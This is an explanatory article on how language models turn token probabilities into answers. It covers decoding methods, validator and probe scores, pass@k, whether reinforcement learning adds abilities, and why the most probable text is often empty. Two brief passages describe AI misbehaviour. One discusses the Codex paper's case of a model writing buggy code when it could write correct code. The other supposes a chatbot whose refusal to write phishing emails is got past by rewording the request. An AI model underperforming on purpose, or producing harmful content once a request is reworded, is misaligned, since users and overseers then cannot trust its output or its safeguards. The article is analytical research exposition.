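# What a language model can produce, what it outputs by default, and what its own ratings reveal

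## How a language model arrives at the answer it gives

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the words so far. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude builds its reply by using those probabilities to choose one piece at a time. The same model could therefore have given many other replies to the same question, and some of them may be better. A model can also rate an answer it is given, and the rating does not always match what the model outputs when it gets only the question.

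In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model whose parameters anyone can download, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. The model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. It did not produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 tries. The researchers then showed the model each candidate answer in turn and asked whether it was correct. For "Volvo Buses", the model gave the word "True" a probability of 0.980.

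The model's high rating for the right answer does not show that it had that answer all along, because its ratings did not favor it over other answers. It also put 0.980 on "True" for "BMW Group" and 0.941 for "BMW".

Newer models show a similar pattern across many questions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It stated the right score for about 50% of games, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. (Blind guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones, so these percentages are not directly comparable.)

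### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model produces only these probabilities. A separate step then picks a token, using a rule chosen by the people running the model.

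The probability of a whole answer, its *sequence probability*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

These products shrink quickly as a text gets longer. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a sequence probability below one in a billion. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Some also divide this sum by the number of tokens, so that a long answer doesn't score lower just because of its length.

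Suppose someone asks a model which US city hosted the 1984 World's Fair, and the model puts all its probability on four answers of two tokens each. The correct answer is New Orleans. The first token is "New" with probability 0.6 or "St." with probability 0.4. After "New" comes "York" (0.55) or "Orleans" (0.45). After "St." comes "Louis" (0.9) or "Paul" (0.1). Multiplying the two probabilities for each answer gives New York 0.33, New Orleans 0.27, St. Louis 0.36 and St. Paul 0.04.

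*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token. Here it takes "New", then "York", so it returns the same wrong answer on every run. The model's most probable answer is St. Louis, at 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks "New" before the second token's probabilities are used. Greedy decoding can therefore miss the *mode*, the single most probable text (though the mode is often a poor text for other reasons). It reliably finds any answer with a sequence probability above one half, such as "BMW" in the Volvo case, because every token in such an answer must also have a probability above one half.

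*Sampling* picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where the length of each piece is the probability of its token. Sampling token by token produces each whole answer with exactly the probability the model gives it. In 100 runs of the example, we would expect about 36 answers of St. Louis, 33 of New York, 27 of New Orleans and 4 of St. Paul. A person who asks once will probably get a wrong answer, though the right one is not rare.

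*Temperature* is a setting that changes the token probabilities before the draw. At temperature $T$, a token $v$ with probability $P(v)$ gets the new probability

$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values favour the tokens that were already probable, and as $T$ approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. Higher values even the probabilities out. For the four cities this gives:

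| Answer | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| New Orleans (correct) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| St. Louis | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| St. Paul | 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the most probable answer, St. Louis, less probable. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it favours "New" over "St." regardless of what follows. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, show that outside special cases, no single token-level temperature has the same effect as sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Here, squaring the four whole-answer probabilities and rescaling them would raise St. Louis to 0.41. The formula does not depend on which answer is true, and the probability of the correct answer hardly changes between temperatures of 0.5 and 2.

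Many chatbots also discard improbable tokens before drawing one. The common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.85 would remove "Paul" as an option after "St.", so St. Louis would have the full probability of 0.40.

### What post-training and thinking change

The probabilities come first from training on a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make that text as probable as possible, and the result is a *base model*. As Aboulalaâ points out, no term in this objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a text is typical rather than correct. A base model given the World's Fair question might well continue with another quiz question, because that is what comes next on many web pages.

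*Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The model still computes a probability for every possible next token, but post-training changes these probabilities, so they no longer estimate how often a text would occur in the training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could complete factual sentences from Wikipedia. Because a post-trained model can continue such a sentence in several plausible ways without stating the fact in question, the study added a second version of the task that kept the surrounding text and ended with a direct question.

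*Thinking* is text that a model writes to work towards an answer before giving it. It consists of tokens like any other text, and it becomes part of what the model conditions on when it answers. The overall probability of an answer $a$ is then an average over all the thinking texts $t$ that could have come first:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_t P(t \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, t)$$

Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, because there are far too many possible thinking texts. Instead, it can be estimated by running the model many times and counting how often each answer appears. An answer can look nearly certain after one thinking text and still be uncommon across runs.

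Some models let users switch thinking on and off, which makes its effect easy to see. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for the name of the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right name, Birendra. When the researchers switched thinking off again and put the recalled facts into the prompt, leaving out the one that revealed the answer, the model again answered correctly.

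The content of the thinking explains only part of its benefit. In another experiment, the same team replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. First-try accuracy on a set of 1,000 factual questions was 26.2%, against 20.6% with no thinking. The filler contains no information about any question, so this gain can't come from recalled facts. Writing the sentence only once led to lower accuracy than repeating it, which suggests that the extra computation itself helps.

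### The default output

The *default output* is the response a model gives when asked once, in plain words, at its ordinary settings. It is what most users see, but it is less stable than the name suggests because it depends on the prompt, the settings and chance.

The prompt's effect on the answer varies. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, note that changing a prompt, or even adding unrelated information to it, can change outputs unexpectedly. But when Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of the same short factual questions across 13 models, they found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. All but one of the models did worse when a question was reversed, for example when asked which band played its first gig at a certain club rather than where the band played it.

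The ordinary settings also differ between models. Anthropic keeps thinking permanently on for Claude Fable 5.2, sets effort to "high" unless the user changes it, and tells programmers not to set temperature or top-p. A greedy answer from Gemma 2 and a reply from Fable 5.2 are both default outputs, but quite different processes produce them, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

In the World's Fair example at temperature 1, each answer has less than a 40% chance of being the default output on a given run.

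### Three ways to rate an answer

The **generator score** is the sequence probability of an answer, or its logarithm, used as a rating of that answer. It measures how likely the model is to produce exactly those words. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so a higher probability for one correct answer leaves less for the others. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, but no one would expect the model to name them equally often. The same goes for "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", two names for one condition.

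The **validator score** is the probability that the model puts on "yes" or "true" when it is asked, in a new prompt, whether a proposed answer to the question is correct. The scores for different answers don't have to add up to one, so a good validator would give every noble gas a score close to one. A lenient validator can accept answers that contradict each other, as Gemma 2 did with BMW Group and Volvo Buses.

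A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether an answer is correct. As the model processes a question and an answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. The probe takes a weighted sum of one layer's list and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on a separate set of about 2,000 questions, and it ranked "Volvo Buses" first in the Volvo case. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with downloadable parameters. It also requires answers that someone has already labeled right or wrong, so a probe's rating reflects those labels as well as the model.

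Here are the four cities again, with invented validator and probe scores:

| Answer | Generator score | Validator score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.33 | 0.88 | **0.52** |
| New Orleans (correct) | 0.27 | **0.91** | 0.41 |
| St. Louis | **0.36** | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| St. Paul | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Each rating ranks a different answer highest. If greedy decoding gave New York as the default output, the generator score is highest for another wrong answer, the validator score is highest for the right answer by a small margin, and the probe score is highest for New York. Real models may do better or worse than this. The questions are whether they rate answers they did not give above their default output, and whether those answers are better. If so, the model might have knowledge or ability that its default output does not show. The result might also show only that checking an answer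 is easier than finding one, or that the rating is high for wrong answers too.

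## What it means to say a model can produce an answer

A claim that a model "could have given" a better answer can mean very different things. In the weakest sense, it means that the answer had a probability above zero. The calculation that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every possible answer has some chance of appearing unless the sampler discards improbable tokens. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) notes that, without such filtering, a model would eventually solve every problem given unlimited samples.

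Nonzero probability is too weak a test of whether a model can produce an answer. A program that ignores the question and picks tokens uniformly at random would pass it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the program has about a 1 in $10^{940}$ chance of writing one particular 200-token proof, but nobody would say that it can prove the theorem. The test can also be too strict, because top-p sampling gives many answers zero probability without changing the model's parameters.

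### One success in k tries

A stricter meaning sets a budget of tries. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$, this gives 1% for one try, about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. Whether the model "can" solve the problem depends on how many tries it gets, and no particular number is the natural choice.

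Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different results at higher $k$. Suppose one model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@k is 30% for every $k$. Another model solves each problem in 30% of its samples. Its pass@1 is also 30%, but its pass@10 is 97%.

The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They drew $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated

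$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct answer. Two correct samples out of 200 give an estimated pass@100 of 75%. Putting the observed 1% into the simpler formula would give 63%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low. (With only a few samples, any estimate of a model's ability is much less certain.)

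Pass@k counts a correct final answer however the model arrived at it, so guessing inflates the score when there are few possible answers. Five random guesses on a true-or-false question include the right answer 97% of the time, and ten guesses on a question with four options include it 94% of the time. Answers in the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guesses in that range would include the right answer 12% of the time in 128 tries and 64% of the time in 1,024. A model that merely favors plausible-looking numbers would do better. Guessing is much less of a problem with programming questions, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to have done so by luck.

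### What repeated sampling finds

Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Three years later, Brown and colleagues took the same idea as far as 10,000 samples per problem:

| Model | Task | Tries | Solved in one try | Solved in at least one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Programming contests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 160M | Math problems | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
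| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Fixing real software bugs | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |

The Pythia result is the most striking but probably the least informative. Pythia 160M is a tiny research model, and many answers in that math test are small whole numbers, so a lot of the 57% could be guessing. No Pythia model solved any programming-contest problem in 10,000 tries, which is consistent with guessing on the math test, though Brown and colleagues suggest the cause was a lack of code in Pythia's training data.

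For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, they read 105 pieces of reasoning that had led to correct answers on grade-school math problems. More than 90% were sound. Of the 15 pieces on problems the model solved in at most a tenth of its samples, 11 were sound, one was not, and three were for a problem with a mistake in the answer key. So the model was mostly not guessing, even on problems it rarely solved.

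A correct answer among 10,000 samples is useful only if someone can identify it. On a harder set of math problems, the share for which Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer (pass@k) rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a separate model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't select an answer that appears in 1% of samples, however many samples there are.

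A perfect checker can pick out a correct answer whenever at least one of the k samples is correct, so the model's accuracy with the checker equals its pass@k. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, note that with such a checker Llama 3.1 8B can match a model almost nine times its size on two math tests. Few tasks have a perfect checker, but formal mathematics does, because a program such as Lean can verify each step of a proof written in its language.

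In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Nobody would expect one response from the same model to contain such a proof. Pass@10,000 doesn't describe the result either, because its formula assumes separate tries at the whole problem, while agents working for days can build on partial results. The ability belongs to the whole system of model, agents and checker, and perhaps in part to people outside it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

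### Asking differently and training a little

"Can" might also mean that the model would give the answer if someone asked in another way. Chen and colleagues include this sense in their definition of capability, in the Codex paper's appendix on alignment. They count a model as capable of a task if it has even a latent capacity for it. A model qualifies if someone can get it to do the task by changing the prompt, training it on far less data than its original training used, or editing its internals. It also qualifies if it can do some other task that requires this one.

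The paper then defines a model as misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it can both output A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex against this definition with 158 programming problems. Before each problem, they placed three worked examples from other problems, with either correct solutions or solutions containing a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex did better after the correct examples even though they did not contain the solution to the new problem, so Chen and colleagues concluded that it could write better code than it did after the buggy ones.

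The experiment supports the first half of the definition better than the second. Chen and colleagues assumed that Codex could easily be trained to detect whether a user wants correct code, but they did not train it to do so. They also considered whether the buggy prompts were so unusual that Codex could not write good code after them, but thought this unlikely to matter much, since such bugs are common in public code. Another objection is that a model trained to continue text should continue buggy code with buggy code. On that view, Codex did what its training rewarded, and calling the result misalignment blames the model for not doing a task nobody had trained it to do. The definition still applies, because it depends on what the user wants, but it does not explain why the model fell short.

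Changing the prompt can also give the answer away. If someone tells a model to reply "New Orleans" to every question and then asks where the 1984 World's Fair was held, the correct reply isn't evidence that the model knew. Light training has the same weakness, since even a few examples might teach the model something new. Chen and colleagues exclude methods that add capabilities, but they give no test for telling these from methods that bring out existing ones. As a rough guide, the less training a model needs relative to its original training, the more plausible it is that it already had the ability.

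### Separating attempts from successes

Philosophers have long analyzed human ability with a conditional. In the simplest version, a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. In a version for language models, an output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task. The model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under some conditions, such as a certain prompt and sampling settings.

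One way to tell whether a reply is an attempt to answer is to change the question. An attempt should change when a relevant detail changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a model is instructed to always reply "New Orleans" and is asked which city hosted the 1984 World's Fair. It gives the same reply when the year is changed to 1982, when Knoxville hosted the fair. The reply is therefore not an attempt to name the host city, and it isn't evidence of whether the model can.

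This also explains why a refusal does not show inability. Suppose post-training makes a chatbot refuse to write phishing emails, but a reworded request reliably gets one. The training made the model attempt the task less often without changing its success rate when it does. Similarly, if the best explanation for Codex's buggy code is that it continues the style of the earlier examples, the code was not a failed attempt at correct code.

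The account is stricter than pass@k. A model that attempts a problem in every sample but solves it in only 1% of them lacks the ability, because it does not succeed reliably, even though its pass@1,000 is almost 100%. If a checker filters the samples, the model and checker together may have the ability, but then it makes more sense to treat the combination as the thing being tested.

However, there is no fixed threshold for "reliably", and some attempts are hard to identify. If a model has memorized an answer, researchers need new questions that require the same skill, and these may not exist for an isolated fact. Tests of behavior also can't distinguish between two internal procedures that always give the same outputs. The hardest case is a model that post-training has changed so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to attempt a harmful task. The model might succeed if it attempted the task,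 so the conditional could be true, but it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists draw a related distinction between performance and competence, which goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies it to language models. *Performance* is how well a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task. *Competence* is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the material.

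Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to models mostly in one direction, suspecting memorization when a model succeeds but taking failure as proof that it lacks the ability. Failure can have other causes. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models on pairs of sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Asking the models which sentence was better English often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task on top of tracking grammar. A model can also fail because it has too little computation. One experimental model, built to repeat its internal processing before answering, filled a blank in a sentence wrongly after a few repetitions and correctly after more. In small networks trained on arithmetic, memorized answers can interfere with a general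 method the network has already learned.

It is hard to tell when such an explanation is fair. Researchers found that language models could solve letter puzzles in which, for example, ABC becomes ABE and the model must change MNO in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, the explanation is fair if the cause of the failure lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. One way to test this is to give the model a tool for counting and no other help.

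Without such tests, almost any failure could be blamed on bad conditions. "Ideal conditions" also need limits, because if they include unlimited samples, a model counts as competent to give any answer with a probability above zero. Opinion is equally divided on what success shows. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes two extreme camps. One takes success on a cognitive task as enough to show a cognitive capacity. The other holds that no amount of success is enough, because it regards the models as little more than look-up tables with some randomness. This dispute matters to the narrower question of whether a model can produce a certain answer mainly because a model that only looks up the answer will probably fail when the question is changed.

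### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The choice of meaning matters greatly in one current dispute. Developers improve models' reasoning with *reinforcement learning* on problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples several answers, the program marks each right or wrong, and training makes the texts that led to right answers more probable. This usually raises pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it does so by raising the probability of answers the model could already produce.

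They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after this training, on math, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at small $k$, but as $k$ grew to the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. At $k = 128$ on one math benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

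For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its samples. Training raises this rate to 50% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two.

| Tries | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 10% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who asks once, though it has gained no new problem and lost two.

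A model could reach a correct answer by guessing at such high $k$, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. On the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is too few to settle much. The programming results, which guessing can't easily explain, showed the same crossover. Raising the temperature until the trained models' outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap, so their lack of variety was not the whole cause.

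The training method gives a reason to expect this pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when none of the samples for a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. Yue and colleagues used eight samples per problem in their controlled runs. With that many samples, a problem with $p = 0.01$ gives no correct sample 92% of the time. The curriculum paper argues that a planned progression of training problems can get past this limit. Yue and colleagues found that training on reasoning written by a stronger model raised pass@k across the whole range of $k$, presumably because that reasoning contained methods the smaller model would hardly ever have sampled.

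Some results suggest otherwise. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), *reinforcement learning* mainly sharpened a model's existing abilities when it followed training on worked solutions to the same questions, but it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. The suggested explanation is that a model explores more if it has not seen the solutions. This is only weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, because their math models also skipped the worked solutions, and their base models sometimes overtook the trained ones only at hundreds of tries. The trained model in the table is also ahead or level until about 32 tries.

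*KARL* (2026) makes a stronger claim, about agents that search for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen, which the paper takes as proof that the agent learned something beyond what the base model knew. But the invented model above shows the same pattern without having learned to solve anything new, scoring 60% in two attempts after training against 56% in sixteen before. The KARL result shows a large gain in efficiency. Showing a new ability would require giving the base model many more attempts at the problems it seemed unable to solve.

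*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) made that kind of check on 29 grade-school math problems that a small model, under greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before training but correctly afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and on average 23.5% of its samples were correct. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out existing ability, while longer training can add modest reasoning gains in models with room to improve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes its test on a 14-billion-parameter model, which cost about three dollars, as decisive. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 figures match 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, the fall amounts to a single problem.

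Current evidence suggests that short training runs on small models mostly make answers the models could already produce more likely. That may not hold for the much larger models and longer runs at the leading companies, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. If the effect is mostly sharpening, methods such as power sampling, which sharpen a base model's probabilities over whole answers during sampling, should reproduce some of the gain without training.

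Part of the dispute is about what "new ability" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem with any number of tries. A model that can output any text could never gain a new ability in this sense. With a limit of 1,000 tries, training that raised an answer's probability from one in a million to one half would count as adding an ability, since the base model would have had a 0.1% chance of finding the answer. The same change could also be described as making an existing answer much more likely.

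## Why the most probable text is often not the best text

Searching for the text with the highest sequence probability, called the mode, is an unreliable way to get a model's best answer. Greedy decoding often misses the mode, but a more thorough search can find it. When researchers ran such a search on translation models, the most probable translation was often empty.

### The most probable text is not a typical one

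Aboulalaâ explains the mode, or most probable outcome, with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If someone flips it 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of every flip. But the probability of that sequence is only $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. A typical run has about ten tails, and about 94% of runs have between 5 and 15. Each sequence with exactly ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable than all heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so their combined probability is 13%.

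Human writers often use words that aren't the most predictable, so a text that always uses the most probable next word is unusual, and sampling will almost never produce it.

Whether the most probable text is worse than a typical one depends on what the less probable word choices are. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) describes four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast", where each position has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rarer words with 1% each. About two thirds of the sentences contain only rarer words, but the most probable sentence consists of the four common ones. It is therefore bland, which is bad in a novel and possibly good in a technical manual. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a case where the most probable text is clearly better. If every word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake,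 the average story has ten mistakes and the most probable one has none.

### How an empty answer can win

A model ends its text by producing a special end token, so an answer is empty if that token comes first. Each further token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below one. Probability is also split among the different good answers. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% evenly among 1,000 good translations. Each good translation then has a probability of about 0.1%, so the empty one is the mode, or the single most probable output, even though sampling would return a good translation 99% of the time.

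Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found this in real translation models. They searched for the single most probable translation of each sentence. This is feasible because adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They compared this search with greedy decoding and with beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial translations at each step. The test was to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

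| Method | Found the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.4% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search | 42.3% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 100% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The two ordinary methods worked well only because they usually failed to find the most probable translation. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, that translation was almost always empty. A larger model did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Banning translations shorter than a quarter of the original didn't solve the problem, because many of the most probable translations that remained were still much too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models had a built-in bias towards short outputs. These were small models built only for translation, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, but the cause of the problem is still relevant.

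Yoshida and colleagues object that even a well-trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose that a small share of the training examples have one of ten bad outputs in place of a good one, and that a model learns the resulting probabilities perfectly. If a simple sentence has 20 equally good translations, the mode is still a good translation as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific abstract might have $2^{100}$ equally good versions, and the mode would then be good only if the bad share were below $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion were bad, even a perfect model would have a bad mode, although sampling from it would give a bad output only once in a trillion tries.

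Real training data is much noisier than that. In Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation systems, Yoshida found that about 0.39% of 1.9 million German–English pairs, or about 1 in 256 ($1/2^8$), had no English text. If a sentence leaves the translator eight free choices between two wordings, it has 256 good translations, and the empty translation is likely to be at least as probable as any of them.

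If noise is the main cause, the most probable text should be good once the degenerate outputs are excluded, and for short texts it is. Yoshida and colleagues gave a translation model a Chinese sentence about a bombing in Thailand, and the most probable translation was empty. They then searched for the most probable translation of exactly 12 tokens and got "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The empty text was only about five times as probable. Across their examples, the most probable text of a fixed length was nearly always fluent if the length left room for a full sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne had seen something similar on about half of their test sentences, where exact search with the length fixed to that of the human translation scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above the 37.0 of beam search.

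But exact search at a fixed length takes so much computation that Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. For longer answers, they used beam search, an approximate method, with LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and added a classifier that steered the search away from poor outputs. Human raters preferred the steered answers 55% of the time and the ordinary beam-search answers 30.5%. This is weaker evidence, because they trained the classifier on scores of general quality, so it may have improved the answers in ways other than removing degenerate ones.

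### How much information good text carries

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher et al., 2022) offers a more general explanation. Earlier studies had found that people rate more probable text as better up to a point, and as worse beyond it. The paper proposes that this point lies near the entropy of human text.

The *information content* of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a predictable text carries little information and a surprising one carries a lot. *Entropy* is the average information content of texts drawn from a distribution:

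$$I(a) = -\log P(a \mid q), \qquad H = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, I(a)$$

The entropy of 100 flips of the 90% coin is 47 bits, using logarithms to base 2. A sequence with ten tails also has an information content of 47 bits, while the all-heads sequence has only 15. The *expected information hypothesis* is that text people perceive as human-like usually has an information content between $H - \varepsilon$ and $H + \varepsilon$, where $H$ is the entropy of human text and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Nobody knows the true entropy of human text, so Meister and colleagues substituted a model's entropy, estimated from 100 samples per prompt.

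They generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, an early summarization model, using several decoding methods. For each method and task, five people rated each of 200 texts, judging stories on fluency and naturalness and summaries on quality and accuracy. For each prompt, they took the human-written text and the three best-rated machine texts and checked how many were within one standard deviation of the entropy. A larger share of these texts fell within that range than of random samples from the same model, at the 1% significance level. Texts inside the range also had higher average ratings than texts outside it ($p < 0.001$).

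Meister and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right. The tests show that a difference exists but not that it is large. The badly rated stories mostly carried too little information, so the results are stronger evidence about text that is too predictable than about text that is too surprising. Beam search also tends to produce text that is repetitive as well as highly probable, so raters may dislike the repetition rather than the high probability.

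The right amount of information isn't enough to make a text good, either, since a false story can carry as much information as a true one. As Yoshida points out, a word can be improbable because it adds something useful or because it is misspelled, and its probability doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Plain sampling often produces incoherent text. On this account it should do well, since the average information content of a model's own samples equals the model's entropy by definition. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) suggests that the model's entropy is the wrong target. It builds on an earlier proof that a model can be close to the true distribution overall and still, in the worst case, have a very different entropy over long texts. Its method adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the model would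 be over the several tokens after it, so that the average uncertainty matches that of real text. Judge models preferred the method's stories and summaries to those from top-p sampling and other common methods, and it also did better on math problems. The math result is probably the stronger evidence, since judge models may favor text that is familiar to them.

*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that following a model's sequence probabilities more faithfully doesn't make text better. Top-p sampling changes the relative probabilities of the texts it keeps. In the World's Fair example, removing "Paul" raised St. Louis from 0.36 to 0.40 and left New York at 0.33 and New Orleans at 0.27. A version that preserved their proportions would raise all three, to 0.375, 0.34 and 0.28. In tests on small base models with up to 2.8 billion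 parameters, that version produced text less similar to human writing than ordinary top-p sampling did with most settings.

### What post-training changes

Post-training seems to make empty modes much less common, though the direct evidence is old. Yoshida and colleagues used 1,000 instructions to search for the exact modes of LLaMA 7B and two assistants made from it, Alpaca and Guanaco. The base model's mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. The assistants' training data always contained full responses, which probably explains the difference. The assistants had other bad modes instead. Alpaca's was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

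The assistants' empty modes came mainly from open-ended requests. When the base model's mode wasn't empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. Such questions have few good answers to share the probability, so the mode is less likely to be degenerate. (Whether it is also correct is a separate question, and Zenn and Geiping found that this depends on what is being compared.)

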